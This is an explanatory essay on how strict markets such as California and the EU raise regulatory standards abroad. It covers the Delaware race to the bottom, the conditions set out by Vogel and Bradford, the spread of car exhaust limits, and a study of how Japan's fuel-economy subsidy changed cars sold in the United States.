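# Trading up and the California effect: how strict markets raise standards elsewhere

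## How a strict market can raise standards elsewhere

Trading up happens when a country's standards rise towards those of the stricter markets it sells to. The political scientist David Vogel described it in *Trading Up* (1995), a book about food safety, consumer protection and environmental rules in Europe and North America. He called the upward pull of a large, strict jurisdiction on others' standards the "California effect", after the state whose car exhaust limits spread well beyond its borders. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the title phrase for the European case, in which market forces spread European Union rules beyond the Union without a treaty.

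Vogel found that liberal trade policies had often strengthened national rules. Many people expected the opposite, because when goods and money cross borders easily, a manufacturer who dislikes a costly rule can move to a country that lacks it and ship the goods back, so governments that want to keep the jobs have a reason to relax the rule. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, trace how American trade unions, environmentalists and consumer groups based their case against trade agreements on this reasoning. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether European AI rules would spread in the way Vogel described.

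### The Delaware effect

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken rules one after another to keep or attract business. Scholars took the idea from American company law. A firm may register in any state, even one where it does no business (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, 2017). That state's law then governs relations between the firm's managers and its shareholders, and the state collects fees and taxes in return. A small state can therefore earn a lot by writing company law that managers like, while a state that keeps stricter law loses registrations.

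In a 1933 Supreme Court dissent, which Verstein quotes, Justice Louis Brandeis described the contest as a race "not of diligence but of laxity." Delaware won, and in 1974 the law professor William Cary complained that "a pygmy among the 50 states" was setting national corporate policy to increase its own revenue (reprinted in Tax Justice Network, 2014). Writers then extended the term "Delaware effect" to other contests to lower standards within federations, such as states luring factories with weak pollution rules, and later to contests between countries.

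Whether Delaware itself fits the label is disputed. On a rival reading, shareholders pay less for badly governed companies, so states compete to offer law that protects investors, which raises standards. Nobody disputes that companies move their registrations. After a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in early 2024, the state lost a net 11 large public companies by the middle of 2025, according to Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026); it had gained four in the two years before the ruling. Its share of stock-market flotations appears to have dropped from a long-run average near 87% to 61.8% in 2025, a figure from an abstract by Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026). In June 2026 Dell's shareholders voted, with 97% approval, to move the company's registration to Texas, according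 to Revell's *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (2026).

Edwards and Chatman point to a more mundane motive for leaving Delaware than court rulings, the state's annual franchise tax, and their comparison with Texas helps explain regulatory races in general. A company can escape Delaware's tax by registering elsewhere, but it can't escape the Texas franchise tax that way, because Texas taxes business done in Texas. A jurisdiction that regulates something mobile, like a registration, has to worry about losing it. The California effect starts with rules on sales to a jurisdiction's own residents, which carry much less of that risk.

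### From market access to a law at home

Vogel and Kagan call the California effect the mirror image of the Delaware effect. The full sequence runs as follows.

1. A large, rich jurisdiction adopts a strict rule and turns away goods that fail it.
2. A foreign producer redesigns the goods it exports there, because the sales are worth more than the redesign costs.
3. The producer applies the new design to everything it makes, because one version is cheaper than two.
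4. It lobbies its own government to adopt the same rule.
5. The home government does so.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, give two motives for exporters to lobby for a matching rule at home. The rule lets them make a single product in larger volumes, and it raises the costs of domestic rivals that never exported and have not learned to comply. The industry lobbying the government has already done the work of complying, and the government can expect some gain in exports to offset what the rule costs everyone else. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose critique Vogel and Kagan discuss, adds that once firms meet a strict standard in one place, it is hard for anyone to maintain that the standard is technically impossible or ruinously expensive.

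The sequence can stop halfway, so it helps to distinguish two outcomes. A de facto effect occurs when companies apply a jurisdiction's rule outside that jurisdiction although no law there requires it. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production would conform to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, wherever it was sold. A de jure effect occurs when other governments write the rule into their own law. Perkins and Neumayer cite a case study of Indian leather, in which the Indian government banned the import and production of certain chemicals after Germany, the leading buyer, restricted them.

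Vogel's theory is mainly about changes in law. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, thinks this emphasis misses most of what happens. She argues that much of global business follows EU rules, often without other countries changing their own laws. When legislatures do adopt similar rules, they tend to follow their companies, acting after most of the large firms already comply.

Governments may also copy a foreign law without any such commercial pressure. Siegmann and Anderljung list four routes to a de jure effect: governments may copy a rule because they think it is good, the EU may promote it in international negotiations, the EU may make trade benefits conditional on adopting it, or companies that already comply may press for it. Only the last is trading up in Vogel's sense. Everyday usage is looser, and Almada (2025) observes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that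 "Brussels effect" has become shorthand for any influence the EU has on lawmaking elsewhere. Almada also separates out cases in which a law binds foreign firms directly because their product is used inside the EU. Compliance in those cases is a legal duty, so it isn't evidence of a de facto effect.

### Vogel's three conditions

In Vogel's account, whether trade raises standards depends on an alliance between campaigners and producers who gain from a strict rule, a large and rich market that adopts the rule, and international institutions strong enough to spread it.

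The alliance is called "Baptists and bootleggers", after the American alcohol bans that both preachers and smugglers had reason to support. In trade policy the environmentalists are the Baptists, and the firms that can meet a strict rule more easily than their competitors are the bootleggers. Vogel and Kagan point out that open markets make such coalitions more common, because a firm with foreign competitors has more to gain from a rule that hurts them.

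A market's wealth matters because rich electorates tend to want more protection, and its size matters because exporters cannot ignore a large market. The political scientist Miles Kahler pointed out that this assumes rich countries prefer strict rules. They do on environmental and consumer protection, but on finance or telecommunications a rich country may prefer looser rules and export those instead. Kahler also doubted that the savings from uniformity could ever outweigh the burden of a high tax.

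The role of institutions is easiest to see in Europe, where they first weakened the pull of strict markets and then restored it. Germany had banned imports of the French liqueur Cassis de Dijon because it contained too little alcohol. According to Mitchell's review of *Trading Up*, the European Court struck down the ban in 1979 and held that a member state could not generally keep out goods lawfully produced elsewhere in the Community. A strict country that cannot refuse goods made to laxer standards has no leverage over their producers. But the Court allowed rules that a government could show were necessary to protect the public, and in several fields Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark kept product rules strict enough to obstruct trade. The Community responded with common standards close to those of its greener members, though it took a supranational legislature to turn the market pressure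 into law for all of them.

In some fields, strict standards spread almost entirely through institutions. Beth Simmons, a contributor to Vogel and Kagan's volume, studied rules against money laundering and found that other jurisdictions had no commercial reason to copy the strict financial centres and might well profit from staying lax. The large centres got these jurisdictions to tighten their rules by working through international bodies.

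### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford wanted to explain why the EU exports so many rules when the United States, with an economy of similar size, exports so few. Market size is only part of her answer, because a strict market's influence on an industry depends on how much the industry sells there compared with elsewhere. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese firms with strong European sales adjusted to it.

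To influence standards elsewhere, a big market also needs regulators with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to exclude or fine firms that break them. Bradford thought a lack of this capacity would limit the influence of the fast-growing Asian economies for some time. The regulators must also be willing to be strict, since a firm that meets the toughest rule has usually met the milder ones too. Until the 1980s the United States led in consumer and environmental regulation, but in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Vogel (2013) argued that global influence over such rules had passed to the European Union. If two regulators are strict on different points, a firm that cannot separate its markets may end up meeting both sets of rules, and so follow a combined standard that neither regulator required.

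Her fourth condition is that the target of the rule is what economists call inelastic, meaning that it cannot move away. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU decides about their food, so a producer either satisfies the rule or loses those customers. Capital can move, so a tax on financial transactions, Bradford's example, could send the trading to other financial centres. The same condition explains the Delaware case, in which states compete for company registrations that a shareholder vote can move to Texas.

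All of this gets a firm to comply inside the strict market. For the rule to travel further, the firm's production or conduct must also be indivisible, which is to say that keeping one version for the strict market and another for the rest is impossible or too expensive. Bradford separates three grounds for this:

- Economic: separate versions would sacrifice economies of scale. The cosmetics company Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production.
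- Legal: the act cannot take place in one country and not in another. When the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal was dead everywhere, although both firms were American and the American authorities had cleared it.
- Technical: the firm has no practical means of keeping the two apart. An American farmer who wants to grow both modified and unmodified crops has to stop pollen drifting between fields and then use separate equipment, storage and shipping all the way to the consumer. Some farmers have given up and grow only varieties that the EU has approved.

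Many products and practices are easy to vary from one market to another. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs so they can sell different versions in different places, and an employer can give long holidays in France and short ones elsewhere. Technical barriers to separating markets can also fall, and Bradford herself notes that an expensive foreign rule gives companies a reason to invent better ways of doing it.

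### Products and processes

A product standard governs what a product must be like when it is sold, while a process standard governs how it is made, which may leave no trace in the product. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave the classic example of steel, which is the same whether it comes from a filthy furnace or one with the best emission controls. The maker of the dirtier steel therefore has no commercial reason to clean up, and an importing country would have to justify refusing a product with nothing wrong with it. A process standard also raises costs for factories in the country that adopts it, but not for their foreign competitors. Holzinger and Knill (2004) draw the usual conclusion that upward races are more likely than downward ones for product standards.

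Jonathan Golub, whose research Vogel and Kagan summarise, found that the EU set its common product standards near those of its greenest members but often settled for the lowest common denominator on production standards. Germany could threaten to keep out a car, but it had no comparable threat over how a neighbour ran its large industrial plants. Swire concluded that the California effect covers only a small part of environmental law and does not extend to factory emissions, wetlands or rain forests.

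Bradford considers it too narrow to limit the effect to product rules, and her counterexamples are good. Merger control regulates conduct, yet it has more force abroad than most product rules. A government can also make a process standard a condition of entry. The European Community did this when it prepared to ban furs from countries that allowed leg-hold traps, and it won concessions from Canada and, to a lesser degree, the United States. Vogel and Kagan add that a multinational that has learned to meet tough pollution rules may lobby for them wherever it has plants, though they leave open how often this outweighs the usual preference for cheaper rules.

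The distinction between product and process standards is a good first guide to whether a strict rule will spread, but two conditions are more basic. A rule is more likely to spread when the strict jurisdiction can and will refuse entry to those who break it, and when firms can't comply in one place only. Process standards usually meet neither condition, since a steelmaker can run a clean mill in one country and a dirty one in another and sell from either.

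### One version or two

The firm compares the cost of making one version with the cost of making two. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same device in a strict market and a lax one, and meeting the strict rule adds $50 to the cost of each unit. The lax market buys one million units a year, so selling the compliant version there adds $50 million a year. Keeping a second, non-compliant version for that market costs $80 million a year in separate design, production and testing. The firm pays the extra $50 on units sold in the strict market either way, so those units don't affect the decision. Selling one version everywhere saves $30 million a year, and customers in the lax market get a device that meets the strict rule.

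If compliance instead costs $120 a unit, selling one compliant version everywhere adds $120 million to the firm's costs. Making a second version still costs $80 million, so the firm makes two.

In general, if *c* is the compliance cost per unit, *L* the number of units sold in the lax market and *F* the yearly cost of a second version, the firm makes one version when *c* × *L* is smaller than *F*. In this example, the firm makes a second version once compliance costs more than $80 a unit. A rule strict enough to push the cost above that level still protects people at home but no longer raises standards abroad. A larger lax market lowers the threshold, so even at $50 a unit the firm would make two versions if it sold more than 1.6 million units there.

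Both sides of the inequality depend on the product. *F* is large in what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", where compliance changes a basic feature at the start of development, so offering two versions would mean maintaining two parallel lines of technology from then on. *F* may be close to zero if the firm already sells different versions in different countries for other reasons. Customers outside the strict market may also see compliance as a mark of quality. If they would pay $45 more for the $120 improvement, its net cost falls to $75 a unit and the firm goes back to one version.

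The firm must first decide whether to stay in the strict market. Assume it earns $200 per unit before compliance costs and cannot raise its prices. The table gives its yearly profit, in millions of dollars, relative to leaving the strict market and selling only the old version in the lax one.

| Units sold in the strict market | Compliance cost per unit | One version everywhere | Two versions | The firm's best choice |
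|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $50 | +25 | −5 | One version |
| 500,000 | $120 | −80 | −40 | Leave |
| 2 million | $50 | +250 | +220 | One version |
| 2 million | $120 | +40 | +80 | Two versions |

Under the $120 rule, quadrupling the size of the strict market makes the firm comply there instead of leaving, but the firm sells the old device in the lax market either way. Whether it meets the rule in the lax market too depends on how cheaply it can make a separate version for each market.

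### What would count as evidence

When a country tightens a rule some years after its main export market did, trading up is one of several possible explanations. The country may have grown richer, and richer countries tend to regulate more effectively. Its officials may have admired and copied the foreign law, learned of the same new danger at the same conferences, or signed a treaty. The political scientist Colin Bennett sorted the causes of such convergence into copying, networks of experts, harmonisation through international regimes, and penetration by outside interests. Trading up belongs mainly to the last category, and a rise in standards is evidence for it only if the rise would not have happened anyway.

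Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the strict market, so they rely on comparisons. If the theory holds, countries whose exporters depend on the strict market should tighten their rules sooner or further than equally rich countries whose exporters sell elsewhere. This link should appear only in the industry the rule covers. Exporters should change their products before their own government acts, and they should lobby for the rule while firms that sell only at home resist it. To test for a de facto effect, researchers check whether a company sells the compliant version where no law requires it, and whether it would have done so anyway to satisfy its customers.

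Counting weakened laws can also understate the downward pressure on standards. A government that wants a stricter rule may hold back for fear of losing investment, a pattern known as regulatory chill. No existing law is weakened in that case, so the count doesn't include it.

Much of the early statistical work fell short of these tests. It measured how open a country was to trade overall, and Perkins and Neumayer object that this measure combines sales to strict and lax partners and includes industries unrelated to the rule. The results were mixed. One study of 48 countries linked openness to stricter limits on lead in petrol, while work on 24 mostly European countries found only ambiguous evidence that trade mattered. *What Drives the Upward Spiral in Environmental Policy?*, which measured how strict environmental rules were in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005, found a clear rise in strictness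 and clear evidence of international harmonisation, but no effect of economic competition.

Perkins and Neumayer wanted to distinguish the effect of trade with strict markets from the effect of trade in general. They chose to study car exhaust limits because many countries have adopted them, they apply to the product itself, and trade statistics record cars and their parts separately from other goods.

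## How car exhaust limits spread from California

California began a statewide effort to control car pollution in 1957 and first regulated exhaust in the early 1960s. Over the next five decades, the US federal government, Japan, Europe and dozens of developing countries adopted similar limits. Trade explains only part of this. Inside the United States, the limits spread largely through an unusual provision of federal law.

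### California's waiver

Congress first provided for federal exhaust limits in 1965, as state governments were becoming more active. Carmakers faced the prospect of different rules in every state, so in 1967 Congress barred the states from setting their own limits. This is pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Congress made an exception for California, which had a ten-year head start. Judge Beryl Howell recounts this history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion from the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

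California needs a waiver from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can enforce its own exhaust limits, but the agency has few grounds to refuse. The state must determine that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can deny the waiver only if that judgement is arbitrary, if California has no "compelling and extraordinary conditions" that call for separate standards, or if the standards conflict with another section of the Clean Air Act. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and fully denied only one.

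The federal government largely copied its first exhaust limits from California's. In 1988 California required cars to have on-board equipment to diagnose emissions faults, and Congress did the same two years later. Congress had set California up as a test site and then copied what the state had tried. Federal law changed without exporters having to lobby for it, so this was a de jure effect but not trading up.

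In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt California's limits instead of the federal ones if they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers two years' notice. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's limits. California's air regulator estimated that the states following its standards accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles, and 25.4% of those of heavy vehicles. Because the copies must be identical, carmakers never have to build a third version. Each state that switches moves its buyers from the lax market to the strict one, so carmakers have less reason to build a separate car for the lax market.

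### German exporters and the European limits

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) by 1975, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Nobody yet had the technology to do this. The EPA and Congress postponed the limits several times, according to *Regulatory emission limits for mobile sources and the Porter hypothesis* (Franckx, 2014), a survey funded by an association of catalyst makers. By 1977, however, only about a tenth of car models complied without a catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust chemically before it leaves the car.

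Foreign carmakers had to meet the same limits to keep selling in America. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) reports that Japan tightened its rules soon after the American decision and put them into force in 1978, five years before the United States did. In Europe, a United Nations commission set the limits at the time. Germany and Britain, the two large car exporters, proposed that it adopt the American ones. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the plan, and Europe adopted milder limits. Vogel's theory predicts this division between governments, even though those that wanted the stricter limits lost.

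Germany tried again in the 1980s, when its public had become alarmed about acid rain. According to several case studies that Perkins and Neumayer draw on, German carmakers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that could meet stricter limits. Rules closer to the American ones would therefore give them an advantage over some of their European rivals, at least for a while, and this strengthened their government's support for such rules. The German government might have acted on acid rain without any help from exporters. But the exporters had less to lose from a strict rule than other European carmakers did, and a government can more easily campaign for a rule that its own industry can accept.

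In 1990 the Community's environment ministers decided that new light vehicles sold in 1993 would have to match the American limits of 1987. The resulting standard, Euro 1, dates from 1992. Agreement was easier than in the UN commission, which worked by consensus, because the Community's ministers increasingly decided by qualified majority and no single government had a veto like the one France had used.

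### Developing countries follow Europe

The EU tightened its limits with Euro 2 in 1996, Euro 3 in 2000 and Euro 4 in 2005. For petrol cars, the combined limit on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides fell from 0.97 grams per kilometre under Euro 1 to 0.18 under Euro 4.

Saikawa counted the countries with limits at least as strict as Euro 1 or its early American and Japanese equivalents. There were two in 1976, 46 in 2000 and 67 in 2009. The 2009 figure includes 36 developing countries, among them Bangladesh and Nepal, and no treaty required them to act. One survey still treated the American limits as the world's benchmark in 1996, but by the time the "California effect" reached most developing countries, they were copying the Euro standards. Chile was an exception and based its rules mainly on American ones.

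Carmakers in poorer countries often can't follow Vogel's sequence, in which firms switch all their production to the cleaner design and then lobby for a law at home. A cleaner car costs more to build, so a firm that offers it voluntarily loses buyers to rivals with cheaper, dirtier models. Advanced engines and catalytic converters also need better fuel, and refineries rarely upgrade until a government requires it. Perkins and Neumayer argue that these obstacles give exporters a strong reason to lobby, since a law binds their rivals too and usually comes with rules on fuel. Saikawa quotes a Vietnamese newspaper, which wrote that local carmakers could meet strict limits but "won't exert themselves unless the government forces them to."

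Multinationals with factories in a poorer country may lobby for stricter limits there for similar reasons, a process researchers call "investing up". Carmakers often develop a model for a whole group of countries, and its engine has to meet the strictest country's limits. If several countries in a region require Euro 3, the same engine may go into cars for a neighbour that requires only Euro 1. A stricter law in that neighbour then costs the multinational little, and it deprives local firms of their main advantage, the ability to build cheap cars with old technology. Some writers instead suspect multinationals of mobilising against tighter rules in developing countries.

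China faced pressure from both exports and investment. Until the early 1990s its carmakers sold almost everything at home, and their few exports went mainly to developing countries without exhaust limits. Foreign companies could build cars in China only through joint ventures, in which they could own at most half. Saikawa interviewed 41 managers, researchers, officials and professors in 2008 and 2009, and learned that the firms with cleaner technology had lobbied Beijing to adopt the European standards. Other domestic firms strongly opposed them. The government wanted cleaner air and a car industry that could compete abroad, and it adopted the standards in 2000.

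### Measuring the pull of export markets

Such stories could be exceptions, so Perkins and Neumayer assembled data on up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country's limits for new petrol cars from 0 to 4. Countries with no national limits, or limits weaker than Euro 1, got a 0, and grades 1 to 4 matched Euro 1 through Euro 4. The sample excluded rich countries and EU members, but they still counted as export markets, where the grade could go up to 5.

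For each country, the researchers multiplied the value of the cars and car parts it sold to each foreign market by that market's grade, then added up the results. A country that sells $2 billion worth to a market graded 5 and $1 billion worth to a market graded 0 scores 10. One that sells $3 billion worth to markets graded 1 scores 3. The measure depends on the amount sold to strict markets, not the share, so a country that sells $200 million worth, all of it to a market graded 5, scores 1.

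They first compared countries using grades for 2008 and average exports and investment from 2003 to 2007. Countries with higher export scores had stricter limits. In an analysis of 112 countries that also accounted for income and the number of cars on the road, an increase of one standard deviation in the export score raised the odds of a standard one step stricter by 90.2%. For a country with an even chance of having at least Euro 2, that would mean a rise from 50% to about 66%. A similar increase in the stock of foreign investment in the car industry raised the odds by 44.7%, which would bring the same country's chance to about 59%.

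Neither total trade nor total foreign investment, each measured against the size of the economy, had a significant effect on a country's exhaust limits in this comparison. This counts against the idea that trade in general makes governments stricter, perhaps by exposing them to foreign ideas. When the researchers added these two measures, the export score remained significant, but investment in the car industry did not.

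Their tougher test followed countries from 1993 to 2008. It compared each country with itself in other years and removed trends common to all countries, so lasting differences such as geography or political culture couldn't produce the result. The export score still predicted stricter limits a year later in every version of the model. Overall trade openness again had no significant effect, but overall openness to foreign investment now did. Investment in the car industry had no significant effect, but the figures had so many gaps that the researchers filled them with zeros, and they warn against reading this as evidence that investing up does not happen. The data also don't show which countries the investment came from. Franckx calls the evidence relatively strong for exports and mixed for investment, which seems right.

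### Importers and competitors

Saikawa gives two reasons why a carmaker might want stricter limits at home. The first, which she calls direct export pressure, is that a country that buys its cars may have adopted limits. This is the California effect as Vogel described it. The second, indirect export pressure, comes from foreign rivals that sell to the same markets. If those rivals start fitting catalytic converters, a carmaker without them looks outdated, and fitting them shows that it can build a modern car. In both cases, the firm then lobbies its own government for stricter limits.

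She followed 129 countries from 1980 to 2000 and asked what predicted the year a country first adopted comprehensive limits. She measured direct pressure by the share of a country's car exports that went to countries with limits. She measured indirect pressure with an index of how strong the country's position was in its export markets, reasoning that an exporter with many markets, or a dominant share of some, has less to fear from rivals.

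Both predictions held for the full sample and for rich and developing countries separately. Her full-sample estimate implies that a country sending all its car exports to regulated markets had about six times the odds of adopting limits in a given year as a similar country sending none there. Adoption in any single year was still unlikely, occurring in only about 1% of her yearly observations. Countries in a weak export position were also more likely to adopt limits, though this result is only marginally significant among developing countries.

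The evidence for pressure from importers is better than the evidence for pressure from competitors. The index of export position does not record whether a country's rivals had adopted limits, which is supposed to be the source of competitive pressure. The index also gives a very low score to a country that exports hardly any cars, and so counts it as highly exposed to competition even though it may have almost no exporters.

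Saikawa's work strengthens Perkins and Neumayer's case in one respect. Their export score rises with the size of a country's car exports, so it could partly reflect that countries with advanced car industries find strict limits easier to meet. Saikawa used the share of exports going to regulated markets, accounted separately for the importance of car exports to the economy, and still found the link.

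### Association or cause

Both studies measured exports before the limits that those exports were meant to explain. This makes it less likely that the limits caused the exports but doesn't rule it out, because a government may announce a standard years ahead, and its carmakers may start winning customers in strict markets before the law takes effect. Saikawa also found that strict limits go with higher exports. When an exporting country had limits, its car exports to a country that also had them were worth roughly twice what would be expected if the importer had none. This difference did not appear among developing countries as a group, though the poorer middle-income countries exported more after adopting limits, whether or not the importing countries had them.

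A government's industrial policy could also produce both the exports and the limits. China's leaders wanted a car industry that could sell abroad, and a government with that aim may tighten the rules to make its firms improve, whether or not they ask for it. Officials may also look to their main trading partners when deciding what limit is reasonable. Export markets would matter in all these cases, but only lobbying by exporters fits the sequence Vogel described. Neither data set records lobbying, so the evidence for it comes from interviews and case histories.

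Besides responding to export pressure, governments seem to have imitated and learned from one another. In Saikawa's results, countries were more likely to adopt limits as more other countries had them, and if they belonged to more international environmental organisations. Foreign aid made no difference, and neither did the amount of carbon dioxide from a country's transport, which she used as a stand-in for local air pollution. The association between car exports to strict markets and stricter limits at home is still probably at least partly causal, because it appears in two data sets with different measures and general openness to trade does not account for it.

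### Stricter laws and cleaner air

The grades are based on laws, and actual exhaust emissions may differ from what those laws require. The limits apply to new models when a government approves them for sale, not to cars already on the road. Poor fuel can also keep emissions equipment from working as designed.

There is some evidence that these laws affect what companies do. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015), in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*, estimate that when a country tightens its limits by one Euro step, the inflow of foreign patents on emissions-control technology rises by about 14%. The inflow depended on the gap between the two countries' rules rather than on how strict the receiving country was in absolute terms. Inventors don't usually pay for patent protection in countries where they expect no customers, so the patents suggest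 that companies took the new limits seriously, though they don't measure pollution.

Growth in traffic can cancel the gain from stricter limits. If every car emitted exactly what its limit allowed and drove the same distance, a Euro 4 fleet 5.4 times the size of a Euro 1 fleet would emit the same amount of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. Perkins and Neumayer raise this possibility and note that trade and investment, which helped spread the limits, may also put more cars on the road. They did not try to calculate the net effect.

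A poorer country may also have better uses for the money. *Making the most of the 'California effect'* (2007) compares the costs of several ways to reduce pollution from transport and concludes that California's approach was politically sensible there but not cost-effective. On this view, places with different circumstances may do better to choose their own air-quality goals and ways of reaching them. A strict foreign rule can therefore spread because exporters find it convenient, even to countries where it is a poor fit.

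### Permission from Washington

California has lost a waiver before and kept its influence on carmakers. In 2019 the EPA withdrew parts of a waiver it had granted in 2013. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen then signed agreements with California to keep reducing emissions, because they had already invested in cleaner fleets and saw growing demand for electric cars. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022.

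Congress went further in 2025. That February the EPA relabelled three waivers as "rules", which allowed the Senate to repeal them by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Congress's audit office and the Senate's parliamentarian concluded that this shortcut did not apply to waivers, but Congress used it anyway, and President Trump signed the repeal in June. One of the three waivers had let California end sales of new petrol cars from 2035. This time Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's rules, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*. The EPA can't reissue a repealed waiver in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. California and ten other states are challenging the repeal, but at a hearing in February 2026 the judge said that some of their claims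 face "a significant challenge", according to Atkins (2026), in *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*. The law professor Ann Carlson points out in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* that courts may be more hesitant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency decision. In the summer of 2026 the EPA sent Congress six more waivers, including the one for California's first greenhouse-gas limits on cars, from 2009. In September Howell ordered the agency to take back the four that California had challenged in her court. In November senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn her ruling, although by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the repeals.

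The repeal mainly affects whether California can lead again. It leaves in place the Euro-based limits that China, South Africa and others have written into their own laws. California needs federal permission to set stricter limits, so it can lose its influence over carmakers even if its market stays as large. The carmakers that once adapted to its rules may help to take that permission away when the next rule costs them too much.

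## Japan's fuel-economy subsidy and cars sold in the United States

The studies of exhaust limits compared countries' laws, so they couldn't show how much a strict market changes the products that firms sell elsewhere. In 2009, Japan introduced a subsidy for buyers of fuel-efficient cars. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026), in *Global Policy Spillovers*, measured whether and how much it changed the cars that Japanese makers sold in the United States, where nobody could claim it. They use the term "attribute propagation" for cases where a policy in one country changes a feature of a product there and the maker carries over some or all of the change to the versions it sells in other countries. Political scientists and lawyers had long discussed the idea as the California or Brussels effect, but Ito and colleagues knew of no earlier formal economic framework for measuring its size.

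### Two groups of cars

The subsidy was worth roughly $700 to $1,500, or 5–10% of the price of an average new car. A car qualified if its fuel economy beat the target for its weight, and heavier cars had lower targets. Each model qualified separately, so buyers of one model could get the subsidy regardless of the fuel economy of the maker's other models. In 2013 the government turned the payment into a tax exemption, which was still in place in 2019, when the data end.

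Toyota, Honda, Nissan and several other Japanese makers sold around 15–20% of their cars at home, enough to make the subsidy worth pursuing. They offered many models in both Japan and the United States, including the Honda Civic and the Toyota Corolla, but sold some models in the United States and not in Japan. The subsidy gave them a reason to redesign cars like the Corolla, but not the models unavailable in Japan. This is a natural experiment because circumstances outside the researchers' control exposed some cars to the policy and not others.

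Ito and colleagues estimated the subsidy's effect using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Looking only at Corollas before and after 2009 would mix the effect of the subsidy with everything else that changed, such as petrol prices, while comparing them with American-only models only after 2009 would mix in differences that had existed all along. Suppose fuel economy rose by 15% among the models on sale in both countries and by 6% among the American-only models. The 6% is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and the remaining nine percentage points are the estimated effect of the subsidy.

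The data covered 94 models sold in both countries and 42 sold only in the United States, from model years 2003 to 2019. The method assumes that, without the subsidy, fuel economy in the two groups would have continued to change in parallel. Nobody can check this directly, but the two groups did follow similar paths from 2003 to 2009 and diverged only afterwards. The gap took several years to open fully, as one would expect when carmakers make major changes to a model only every few years. In the main estimate, the subsidy raised the fuel economy of the affected models sold in the United States by 8.65%. Other versions of the analysis, which adjusted differently for the car's type, size and maker, gave estimates between about 7% and 11%.

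### Other explanations

The United States tightened its own fuel-economy rules from 2012. Ito and colleagues argue that this put little pressure on Japanese makers, which already did better than the rules required. Toyota's imported cars, for example, averaged 39.4 miles per gallon in 2009, against a standard of 27.5. But that figure predates the tighter rules, and the data run for another ten years. The study's comparison is a better defence against the possibility that the US rules explain the result, because both groups of cars came from the same makers. The result also held when the analysis let cars and trucks, and each body style, follow separate trends.

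American makers provide a further check because they sold very few cars in Japan, so the subsidy gave them little reason to redesign anything. If their models on sale in both countries had also pulled ahead, something other than the subsidy would have to be the cause. These models did not pull ahead, and in one of three estimates they fell about 7% behind. Ito and colleagues describe these effects as insignificant, but that one is statistically significant, which suggests that some other influence separated the two groups of American models, though in the wrong direction to explain the Japanese result.

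A more serious difficulty is that in 2009 the Japanese government also announced a new standard for each maker's fleet average, which used the same weight-based targets as the subsidy and would become legally binding in 2015. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, matched 675 cars on the Japanese market in 2008 with their 2012 versions. When they accounted for the fleet standard, the estimated effect of the subsidy on makers' redesigns fell by about half. Both measures covered the models on sale in Japan but not the American-only ones, so the later study can't separate their effects. The 8.65% is best read as the combined effect of the subsidy and the coming standard.

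### A third of the improvement

The effect inside Japan was harder to measure because every car there was potentially eligible, leaving none for comparison. Ito and colleagues therefore compared the Japanese versions of the affected models with the American-only models, and estimated that fuel economy in Japan rose by 25.2%. The American improvement of 8.65% is about a third of that, so the makers passed on about a third of the improvement to their American customers. This fraction is rough, because the reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 57% for the Japanese improvement and from about 3% to 14% for the American one.

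If a maker can only choose between selling one version and selling two, it passes on either the whole change or none of it. A phone, for example, either has a USB-C charging port or doesn't, and Apple adopted the port worldwide after the EU required it in a 2022 directive. Fuel economy is a matter of degree, so a carmaker can improve the American version by less than the Japanese one. Indivisibility, the last of Bradford's conditions, can therefore also be partial, and the share passed on is one way to measure it. A share of zero would mean that makers could separate the two markets completely, and a share of one that they could not separate them at all. The average of 0.34 may hide large differences between models, with some makers passing on nearly everything and others very little.

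As a side effect, the Japanese policy made cars heavier in Japan, but it does not seem to have done so in the United States. Heavier cars had lower targets, so a maker could help a model qualify by adding weight. Ito and Sallee found that most cars that gained the subsidy had become heavier as well as more efficient, except for the very small "kei" cars, whose targets barely varied with weight. In the United States, Ito and colleagues found no significant change in the weight of the affected models, and their estimate makes an average weight gain of more than about 2.5% unlikely.

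### Shared redesign costs

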